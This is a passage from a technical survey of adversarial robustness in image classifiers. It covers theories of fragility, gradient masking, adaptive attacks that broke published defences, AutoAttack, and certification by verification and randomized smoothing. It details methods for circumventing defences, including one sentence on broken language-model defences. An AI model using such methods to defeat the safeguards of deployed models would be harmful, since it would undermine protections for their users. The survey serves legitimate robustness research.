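They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, the usual losses keep falling as the weights grow, so only the direction of the weight vector settles. Earlier work had shown that it settles on a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This is also called maximising the margin, but the margin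 is measured relative to the size of the weights, not as a distance in the input space.

In a linear classifier, smaller weights go with a more distant boundary. A calculation for 1,000 mutually perpendicular inputs of length √3072, half in each class, shows how the two can conflict once there is a hidden layer. Vardi and colleagues' robust network gives each training example its own hidden unit, with a threshold that keeps the unit inactive for all the others. Only a perturbation of at least 14 can change an answer, but the network's squared weights add up to about 2,000. A second network has only two hidden units, one for the sum of each class's inputs. It gives exactly the same scores on the training data, and its squared weights add up to about 1.6. However, its boundary is only 1.75 away from each example, because moving an input slightly away from every example in its own class and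 slightly towards every example in the other class changes the score a lot.

The theorem covers every network that gradient flow can converge to, not just this simplified one. If the two classes are of similar size, there is a perturbation of length of order √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples, that changes the network's answer on every training example. The attacker subtracts it from examples of one class and adds it to those of the other. The perturbation points along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, so an attacker who has the training data can calculate its direction without seeing the network. The same direction works for any width and any starting weights. Unlike the unused directions in the previous section, it is a combination of the training images.

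The theorem's main limitation is that it covers only small training sets. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular, it allows about d/3 of them in d dimensions. Random inputs overlap slightly, which lowers the limit to about eight in 3,072 dimensions. Vardi and colleagues extended the theorem to larger sets in which only a few examples have the lowest permitted score. In experiments, the same perturbation changed almost every answer even when there were many more examples than dimensions.

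Later work studied clustered data, which resemble real classes more closely. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that gradient flow on such data finds networks that classify new inputs well but are vulnerable to small perturbations, even though robust networks exist. Min and Vidal conjectured in 2024 that the weights of each hidden unit converge to an average of cluster centres, much like the two-unit network above. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses gradient descent step by step on similar data and identifies this averaging as a cause of fragility. All of these theorems concern ordinary training of networks with a single hidden layer, so they don't establish that the same bias dominates in deep image classifiers.

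### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

A robust network may also need more weights than people usually give it. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest rate at which its output can change with its input. If a network's score has a Lipschitz constant of L and leads by some amount at an input, the boundary is at least that lead divided by L away. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p adjustable parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions closely enough must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

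√(nd/p).

With p ≈ n, roughly the minimum needed to fit the labels, the constant is of order √d. Reducing it to order 1 takes about nd parameters.

The proof starts with a single function, chosen independently of the data. If the data distribution satisfies isoperimetry, the assumption behind the concentration arguments, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs. When the labels are random +1s and −1s, the probability that such a function matches all n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so at least one is likely to fit only if p is about nd/L² or more. Solving for L gives the law, which says that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

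The theorem allows the data to be a mixture of several clouds, such as one for each class. A smooth function with few parameters can separate the clouds, but it can't fit noisy labels within them. The theorem applies only if some labels are unpredictable from the input and the model's training error is below that noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training before the network fits the noise could avoid the theorem's requirement. The parameters also can't be astronomically large, because a few huge parameters could encode a great deal of information.

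CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd, the number of values in the whole training set, is 50,000 × 3,072 = 153.6 million. Bubeck and Sellke show that about this many parameters are enough by constructing a model that stores every training image with its label and whose output fades smoothly to zero away from each image. A common 18-layer network has about 11 million parameters, which makes √(nd/p) about 3.7, compared with 55 for a model with only 50,000 parameters. The theorem leaves constants and logarithmic factors open, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

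The choice of d matters even more. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for the effective dimension of the data, which is smaller than the number of pixel values. With the 216 directions that account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, nd falls to 11 million, about the size of the 18-layer network. With the earlier estimate of 20 dimensions for natural images within a class, it falls to one million. The same network could therefore be far too small or more than large enough, depending on which estimate of d is used.

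In what they call a highly speculative discussion, Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the results of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST. In those results, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The law predicts one to ten million parameters if the data's effective dimension is between 15 and 150. For ImageNet, they estimated that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, networks trained for robustness had at most about one billion.

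Without isoperimetry, the requirement almost disappears. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Wu and colleagues that, for arbitrary distributions, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is only of order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000^(1/3072), or about 1.004, which excludes nothing. The paper also links the law to robustness on new inputs. A smooth model that has fitted the noise has a low loss under attack on its training data but not on test data, so its robustness on the training data is misleading.

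### From smooth scores to average margins

The law concerns the steepest point of a score, which may be far from any photograph. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten also makes its Lipschitz constant ten times as large without moving the boundary. Von Berg and colleagues therefore replaced the constant with class stability, the margin averaged over the data. They proved that if a classifier fits noisy training labels closely enough, its class stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when typical inputs have length about 1. Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers the model can represent, and it roughly equals the model's number of parameters. If p ≈ n, the average margin is at most of order 1/√d, the same scale as in a random network.

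This version covers classifiers whose scores jump, such as networks with rounded weights, but the proof needs a finite set of classifiers. For infinite sets, von Berg and colleagues used the average lead divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score, a quantity that is never larger than the average margin. They trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of the training images. Wider networks had larger average margins, as estimated with attacks. This agrees with the theory, although a theorem that limits the margins of small networks doesn't imply that larger ones will reach the limit. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so they were poor examples of working classifiers.

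Under these assumptions, a large model is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The robust network in Vardi and colleagues' proof stores every training example in its own hidden unit, much like the model that Bubeck and Sellke constructed, yet gradient flow fails to find it at any width. According to von Berg and colleagues, Bombari and co-workers proved in 2023 that enough parameters give a smooth fit in very wide networks whose weights barely change in training, but not in models that train only the last layer on top of random ones. Whether extra parameters improve robustness therefore depends on the kind of model and how it learns.

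### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that even a large network with an ideal training method might be fragile if using fragile cues improves its accuracy on the training data. They define a feature as a function of the input, and call it useful if it is correlated with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse the correlation. One example would be a faint texture that usually appears in pictures of cats. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using this texture, and an attacker can add it to a picture of a dog without a person noticing.

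Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment. They perturbed each training image so that a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the perturbed image with that class. To a person, the new training set consists of mislabelled pictures, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. If the perturbations were specific to the attacked network, the new network should learn nothing useful.

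Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they always chose the next class in the list, so a network that learned to match the visible objects to these labels would get every ordinary test image wrong. The new network still classified 33.4% correctly, so it must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

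The experiment shows that some perturbations contain patterns that are informative about real images, but not that all of them do. Nakkiran had objected in 2019 with a modified attack that fools one network without changing the answers of several others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues also repeated this attack. Training on the resulting images gave an accuracy of only 11.3% when the wrong classes were random and 7.8% when each was the next class in the list. They call such adversarial examples bugs because the examples depend on the weights of one network.

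Bugs are also less stable. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images in the same ways as during training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while those from the modified attack kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct class 85.7% of the time.

To estimate how common bugs are in ordinary attacks, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how much an attack on the original network changed the four networks' average output, then divided this change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the output changed about as much as if the image had changed class, and a score near 0 means it hardly changed. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10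 with a score below 0.10.

| Largest change per value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

By this measure, most successes of the weakest attacks are bugs, but almost none at 8/255 are. Perturbation size alone could explain part of the trend, since a perturbation that only just crosses one network's boundary usually doesn't cross another's, whatever patterns it contains. The modified attack is better evidence that bugs exist, because it was designed to find perturbations that don't transfer, not just smaller ones. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum.

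Sharpness-aware training, which optimizes for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly, gives further evidence for two separate weaknesses. It considerably reduced the share of bugs, but the average perturbation needed to change the other networks' predictions still had a Euclidean length of 0.38, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61. Sharpness-aware training therefore mainly removed bugs, while adversarial training also made the network rely on more robust features.

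Removing the fragile patterns from the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Crawford and colleagues followed Ilyas and colleagues in building a training set of images altered to contain the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Against attacks of size 3/255, a network trained normally on these images reached a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for one trained on unaltered images. But at 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also affected other networks trained on the same altered images, so the network had probably learned non-robust features again.

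### Features that share dimensions

A network may also be fragile because of how it stores the features it has learned, whether or not the features themselves are fragile. Many researchers think a hidden layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its unit values. A layer with m units has room for only m perpendicular directions. If it represents more than m features, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted activation is called interference.

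Superposition works well on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, so they interfere little. An attacker can instead activate many features slightly, choosing the direction of each so that they all push the target feature the same way. Suppose a layer spreads 100 features evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps between one feature and all 100, including itself, then add up to 100/20 = 5. By changing every feature in proportion to its overlap, an attacker can shift the target by √5, or about 2.2, per unit of Euclidean length, compared with 1 if the features were perpendicular. In a single layer, this interference shrinks the distance to the boundary by only about half, and a tenfold reduction would take 100 features per dimension, though several layers could compound the effect.

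In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when each feature is rarer in the training data. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature appeared in 10% to 100% of inputs. Networks with more superposition generally made larger reconstruction errors under attack, except that vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the average interference was half as large in the robust network.

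For a real image classifier, the researchers could only vary robustness and look for signs of superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a small number of active features. The autoencoders described adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than an ordinary one, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Both results fit the account, but the evidence is indirect because adversarial training changes much else about a network.

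In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) varied superposition directly in a classification task. Each input value counted as evidence for one class, and the correct class was the one with the largest total. Because this rule was known, the researchers could recompute the true class after every attack and count only real errors. The network had to pass the information through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. For a layer of fixed width, adding classes steadily lowered robust accuracy.

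The arrangement of the features also affected whether attacks transferred to other networks. When the input values were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, 98% transferred.

The evidence is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They tested whether the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, so overlap in that layer can't be the main cause of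 those attacks' success. With two units, accuracy on unaltered images also fell from 89.3% to 58.7%, but in a replication, a different network kept more of its accuracy and showed the same growth in interference.

Superposition can also appear without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of the classifier's 384 dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay may therefore reduce the weights in unused directions but create a different weakness by crowding the features together.

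### Rival causes and different levels of description

Some of these accounts may describe the same process at different levels. In the two-unit network, small weights make many training examples share one unit, so a perturbation can affect all of them at once. This sharing is a form of crowding in the hidden layer, and the weight decay experiment suggests that pressure towards small weights has a similar effect in larger networks. The law of robustness limits how robust any network of a given size can be, while the bias of gradient descent determines how close training comes to that limit.

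Training networks of increasing size both ordinarily and adversarially can help show whether a lack of robustness comes from too few parameters or from a bias in ordinary training. If the bias were the only cause, adversarial training should work about as well in small networks as in large ones. The sharp rise in robust accuracy at 200,000 parameters on MNIST is evidence against this, at least for small networks. Large networks should become robust without adversarial training if too few parameters were the only cause, but the 18-layer networks in *PRBench* had no robust accuracy after ordinary training. It is unclear whether those networks were large enough to test this, because the estimates of nd for CIFAR-10 differ so widely.

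Non-robust features and superposition are closer to being competing explanations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it, whereas Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern in the data. Neither cause is always necessary. Compression created adversarial examples in the task with known evidence for each class, even though the rule for that task has no hidden fragile cues. A linear classifier that separates two classes directly from the pixels can also be easy to fool, although it has no hidden layer in which features could interfere.

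Both accounts can also explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. A better test would compare two networks, trained without adversarial examples, that have the same training data and clean accuracy but different amounts of interference. The network with less interference should be much more robust if superposition is the main cause, but about as vulnerable as the other if the cause is fragile patterns in the data. One could then repeat the relabelling experiment with a new network that arranges its features differently. It should still learn from the perturbations if they contain patterns from the data, but learn little if they depend on a shared arrangement. Gorton and Lewis note that no method yet exists for controlling superposition in real models, and the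 narrow layers that Stevinson and colleagues inserted control it only at the output.

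## What attacks and proofs can establish about robustness

To compare these explanations, researchers need to know how robust a network is, but they can rarely calculate its robust accuracy exactly, because that would mean checking every permitted perturbation of every test input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Attacks and proofs can still put bounds on robust accuracy.

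### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose a network classifies 920 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack finds a harmful perturbation for 350 of those 920, so at most 570 images are robust at the chosen radius. A proof method then shows that 300 images withstand every permitted perturbation. The robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is therefore between 30% and 57%, with 270 images unresolved. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof method can raise the lower one.

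The upper bound depends heavily on how strong the attack is. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested add-ons for an adversarially trained 18-layer network. The paper's own add-on, A3, rescales the network's internal activity, while an older one, CIFS, suppresses the parts that seem fragile. The table gives the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under increasingly strong attacks.

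| Attack | Adversarial training only | With CIFS | With A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57.0% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 49.1% | 51.3% | 58.7% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 47.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| AutoAttack | 44.3% | 43.7% | 47.3% |

Against a 20-step attack, A3 seems to add 9.5 percentage points of robustness, but against AutoAttack it adds only 3. CIFS also seems to help, but under AutoAttack the network does slightly better without it. Even 47.3% is only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it further.

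Croce and colleagues note that the lower bounds from proof methods often underestimate robustness considerably, especially for networks that weren't trained to make such proofs easier. They therefore report only upper bounds, which they consider much closer to the true value.

### When the slope misleads the search

An upper bound can be far too high if the classifier's slope doesn't lead the attack towards errors, a problem called gradient masking. Take a classifier with a single input x that chooses class A when its lead, 1 − x, is positive. The boundary is at x = 1. From x = 0, a gradient-based attack follows the slope straight to it. Now add a small ripple, so that the lead becomes

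1 − x + 0.02·sin(100x).

The ripple changes the lead by at most 0.02, so the boundary stays within 0.02 of its old position. But the slope at x = 0 is now −1 + 2 = +1, so the attack moves left to lower the lead, away from the boundary. If its steps are small, it gets stuck in a dip at about x = −0.01. An evaluator who trusted this search would call the input robust at ε = 1.2, although there is an error only about 1 away. Comparing points farther apart would show the right direction, since the lead falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.89 at x = 0.1.

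Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that rounding a network's scores very finely makes their slope zero almost everywhere. The rounding hardly changes the network's answers, and an attacker can still estimate the slope of the unrounded scores by comparing scores at nearby points.

Multiplying every score by 1,000 has a similar effect without changing any answer. A lead of 5 becomes 5,000, the computed probability of every wrong class rounds to zero, and so does the slope of the usual loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network whose slope was zero for almost every input value. Projected gradient descent hardly worked on it until they divided the scores by a constant.

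*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced ways around the most common causes of masking. If a defence cleans the image with a step that has no usable slope, the attacker runs that step normally but calculates the slope as if the step left the image unchanged. This works because the cleaned image is close to the original. If a defence makes random changes to the image, the attacker averages the slope over many random draws. Some defences run a long optimisation that moves the image towards a set of natural-looking images, which makes the slope vanish or explode. The attacker can then search directly among images that the optimisation would leave unchanged.

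Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that masking may have spoiled an evaluation:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's weights succeed more often than attacks with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds errors in the ball where gradient-based attacks find none.
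- A larger radius does not make the attack succeed more often.

The ripple example shows several of these signs. At ε = 1.2, about one in twelve random points is misclassified, but the search finds no errors, and it would stay stuck in the dip even with an unlimited radius.

Passing all five checks doesn't rule out masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases. They focus on defences that add random noise inside the network. The random-sampling check is also weak in high dimensions, because random samples rarely reach a nearby boundary whether or not the slope is masked.

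### Defences that failed under adapted attacks

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. The other two used adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the original claim.

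After that, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one with existing tools. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

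One of the thirteen defences resembles the ripple example. It kept only the largest values in each hidden layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image made the scores jump. Its designers did this to make the slope useless, and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image, which evened out the jumps, and the accuracy fell to 0.16%. The defence had therefore ruined the adversarial training as well, because a network doesn't learn to resist adversarial examples if the attack used in training can't find them.

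A second defence was meant to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the classifier's scores shifted. It catches standard attacks because the images they produce either lie just across the boundary, where noise often moves them back, or have unusually high confidence. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for perturbations that gave an image the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. After they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

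Some failures were accidental. One defence ended with the operation log(exp(y)), which leaves y unchanged in theory but made the computed slope unstable, and attacks succeeded once it was removed. Another drew so few random samples for each answer that it misclassified unaltered test images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could cause an error just by submitting the same image repeatedly.

Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that published defences for language models, like those for image classifiers, failed against attacks adapted to them.

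### A standard attack and a public ranking

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that works without tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images on which the earlier ones failed. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

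Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They start with large steps, halve them when the loss stops rising steadily, and restart from the best point so far. One uses the usual loss. The other uses

−(z_y − z_rival)/(z_first − z_third),

where z_y is the score of the true class, z_rival is the highest score of any other class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number cancels out, so scaling can't hide the slope. The third attack looks for the shortest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth makes up to 5,000 random trial changes and uses only the network's scores, which helps when the slope is useless.

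Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks it was more than ten percentage points lower.

*RobustBench* turned this test into a public ranking. Croce and colleagues exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, that give random answers or that run an optimisation for each input, because these designs often make attacks harder to run without making the network more robust. They also invite researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and rank each network by the lowest robust accuracy found so far. This reduces, but doesn't remove, the risk that developers will design networks to resist AutoAttack specifically. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

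### The best results and their cost in accuracy

In the ranking that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, the best CIFAR-10 network for changes of up to 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues published this network in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The ordinary network in the same ranking has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

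Other summaries rank a different network first. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) puts MeanSparse, also from 2024, at the top with a robust accuracy of 75.28%, but the same network is listed at only 73.10% in the *RobustBench* ranking. The most likely reason is that Bunzel counts only AutoAttack results, while *RobustBench* uses the lowest accuracy under any attack. If so, AutoAttack alone overestimated this network's robust accuracy by about two points.

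For ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison is 62.12%, from a network with a clean accuracy of 78.80%. That network also uses MeanSparse, and its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone, so it may also be somewhat too high.

Some of the remaining shortfall may not come from errors by the networks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% as networks and training sets grew, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. A change of 8/255 has arguably altered the true label of those images. If so, the attack succeeds under the corrupted instance definition even though the network has not misclassified the altered image.

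Bunzel also measured how much clean accuracy the robust networks lose. He compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in *RobustBench* with the best ordinary network for the same data and ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last two columns give the average shortfall in percentage points.

| Data and radius | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Below the best ordinary network | Below an ordinary network of similar design |
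|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary networks also have better designs and sometimes more training data. It is still approximate because, for 94 networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average shortfall on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points instead of 17.5.

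Robust networks lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they used to. The ten CIFAR-10 networks most robust to l-infinity changes are on average 5.9 points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary network. Bartoldson and co-workers' network is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the *RobustBench* ranking, but it is much larger, so that comparison understates the accuracy lost to robustness.

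### Watching an attack as it runs

The loss during an attack can mislead, just as the final accuracy can. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of projected gradient descent on small networks for Fashion MNIST, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training that used changes of up to 0.1 or 0.2 per pixel. The loss rose almost identically in the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.39 and 0.44, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that a smooth or slowly rising loss is not a measure of robustness.

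The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Durgule plotted the loss for attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies were also similar (73.0% and 75.3%). The loss curves therefore matched the robustness at that radius but failed to predict it at twice that radius. This supports reporting robust accuracy at several values of ε.

The direction of the slope revealed more about the limits of such diagnostics. At the first step, successive slopes had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2, and the second network was more robust at ε = 0.2. But an erratic slope can also be a sign of masking, and Durgule didn't run AutoAttack, so 68.24% may be too high.

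### Exact verification

A proof of robustness doesn't depend on an attacker's skill. In a network of ReLU units, the scores are linear functions of the input as long as no unit switches on or off. An exact verifier can therefore split the perturbation ball into cases, one for each possible pattern of active units, and solve a linear problem in each. It either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. But if 100 units could be either on or off within the ball, there could be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but Croce and colleagues report that exact methods still don't scale to large enough networks.

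Faster methods calculate a range for each unit instead. Each range is guaranteed to contain the unit's true values but can be much too wide. Suppose two units a and b both equal the input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the score is a − b. The score is always zero, but a method that tracks only the two ranges calculates a range of −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an input that is robust.

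A verifier is a program too, and can have bugs. Talluri cites a test by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verifiers.

### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks, because it needs only their answers. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it in 2019 as a way to certify robustness in the l2 norm. It replaces the original classifier h with a new one, g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, asks h for the label of each noisy copy, and chooses the most common label. The procedure for certifying an input is:

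1. Classify a modest number of noisy copies with h and take the most common class, A.
2. Classify a large number of new noisy copies and count how many of them h assigns to A.
3. From that count, calculate a value p that the true probability of A exceeds with high confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, certify that g chooses A everywhere within a Euclidean distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

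The radius comes from asking how quickly A could lose the vote if an attacker moves x. Moving x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all regions that contain a share p of the cloud, the one that loses most when the cloud moves is a half-space with its flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. After a step of length r, A therefore keeps at least a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

of the vote. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58, and after a step of 0.3, A still has at least 87% of the vote.

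Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to an error, but they had to assume that the boundary of h was nearly flat. Here the formula gives a guarantee whatever the boundary's shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

The number of samples limits the radius. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies receive the label A. If the true probability of A were q, this would happen with probability q^100,000. At 99.9% confidence, we can rule out any q for which that is below 0.001, which leaves

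p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if h never errs under the noise. A million agreeing samples would raise the limit only to 4.3σ, and doubling the limit from 3.8σ to 7.6σ would take about 500 trillion samples.

### Why this does not contradict the weakness of noise tests

Smoothing can derive a robustness guarantee from noisy copies of an input, even though heavy noise often misses a nearby adversarial example. This is partly because the guarantee depends on σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value, rather than on the overall length of the noise vector, which is much greater.

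If a CIFAR-10 image is at distance m from a flat decision boundary and the added noise has length 10m, σ is only 0.18m because the noise is spread over 3,072 values. If all 2,000 noisy copies keep their label, as they almost certainly would, the lower bound p on the probability of keeping it is 0.9966 at 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 2.7σ, or about half of m. Even 100,000 agreeing copies would certify a radius of only 0.69m, although the noise is 10m long.

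Second, the certificate applies to the vote g, not to the original classifier h. Suppose h errs in a thin sliver close to x that noise hits once in a million draws. An attacker who finds the sliver can fool h. But g classifies a point in the sliver by adding noise to it, and if the sliver is thin enough, nearly all the noisy copies land outside it and get the right label. Smoothing removes such weak points by replacing h with g. It doesn't show that h has none, so a company that certified g but deployed h would have no guarantee.

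### What high dimension does to the certified radius

A useful certificate needs a large σ, but h must still classify the noisy copies correctly. The noise is many times longer than the perturbations the certificate covers, because its length is about σ√n and the certified radius is at most 3.8σ. The radius is therefore at most 7% of the length of the noise for a 32 × 32 colour image, and at most 1% for a 224 × 224 one.

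Converting an l2 certificate to the l-infinity norm makes the problem worse. To cover every change of up to ε = 8/255 per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, the certificate needs an l2 radius of ε√n, or 1.74, where n is the number of pixel values. With 100,000 noise samples, the noise's standard deviation σ must then be at least 0.46, almost half of the range from black to white. For changes of up to 4/255 in a 224 × 224 image, the radius must be 6.1 and σ at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range.

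Larger images can tolerate more noise per pixel, since averaging neighbouring pixels cancels some of it. But averaging also removes fine detail, so it helps only if coarse shapes are enough to identify the class. Most perturbations in the l2 ball also change some values by more than ε, so a network doesn't need to withstand them to be robust in the l-infinity norm. The calculation therefore shows the limits of an l2 certificate with Gaussian noise, and a network that fails to get one may still have l-infinity robustness.

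*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations that people can't see, and that smoothing needs a lot of computation. Certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes a billion passes through the network. Each ordinary prediction also requires a vote, but over far fewer copies than a certificate needs.

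### What a certificate covers

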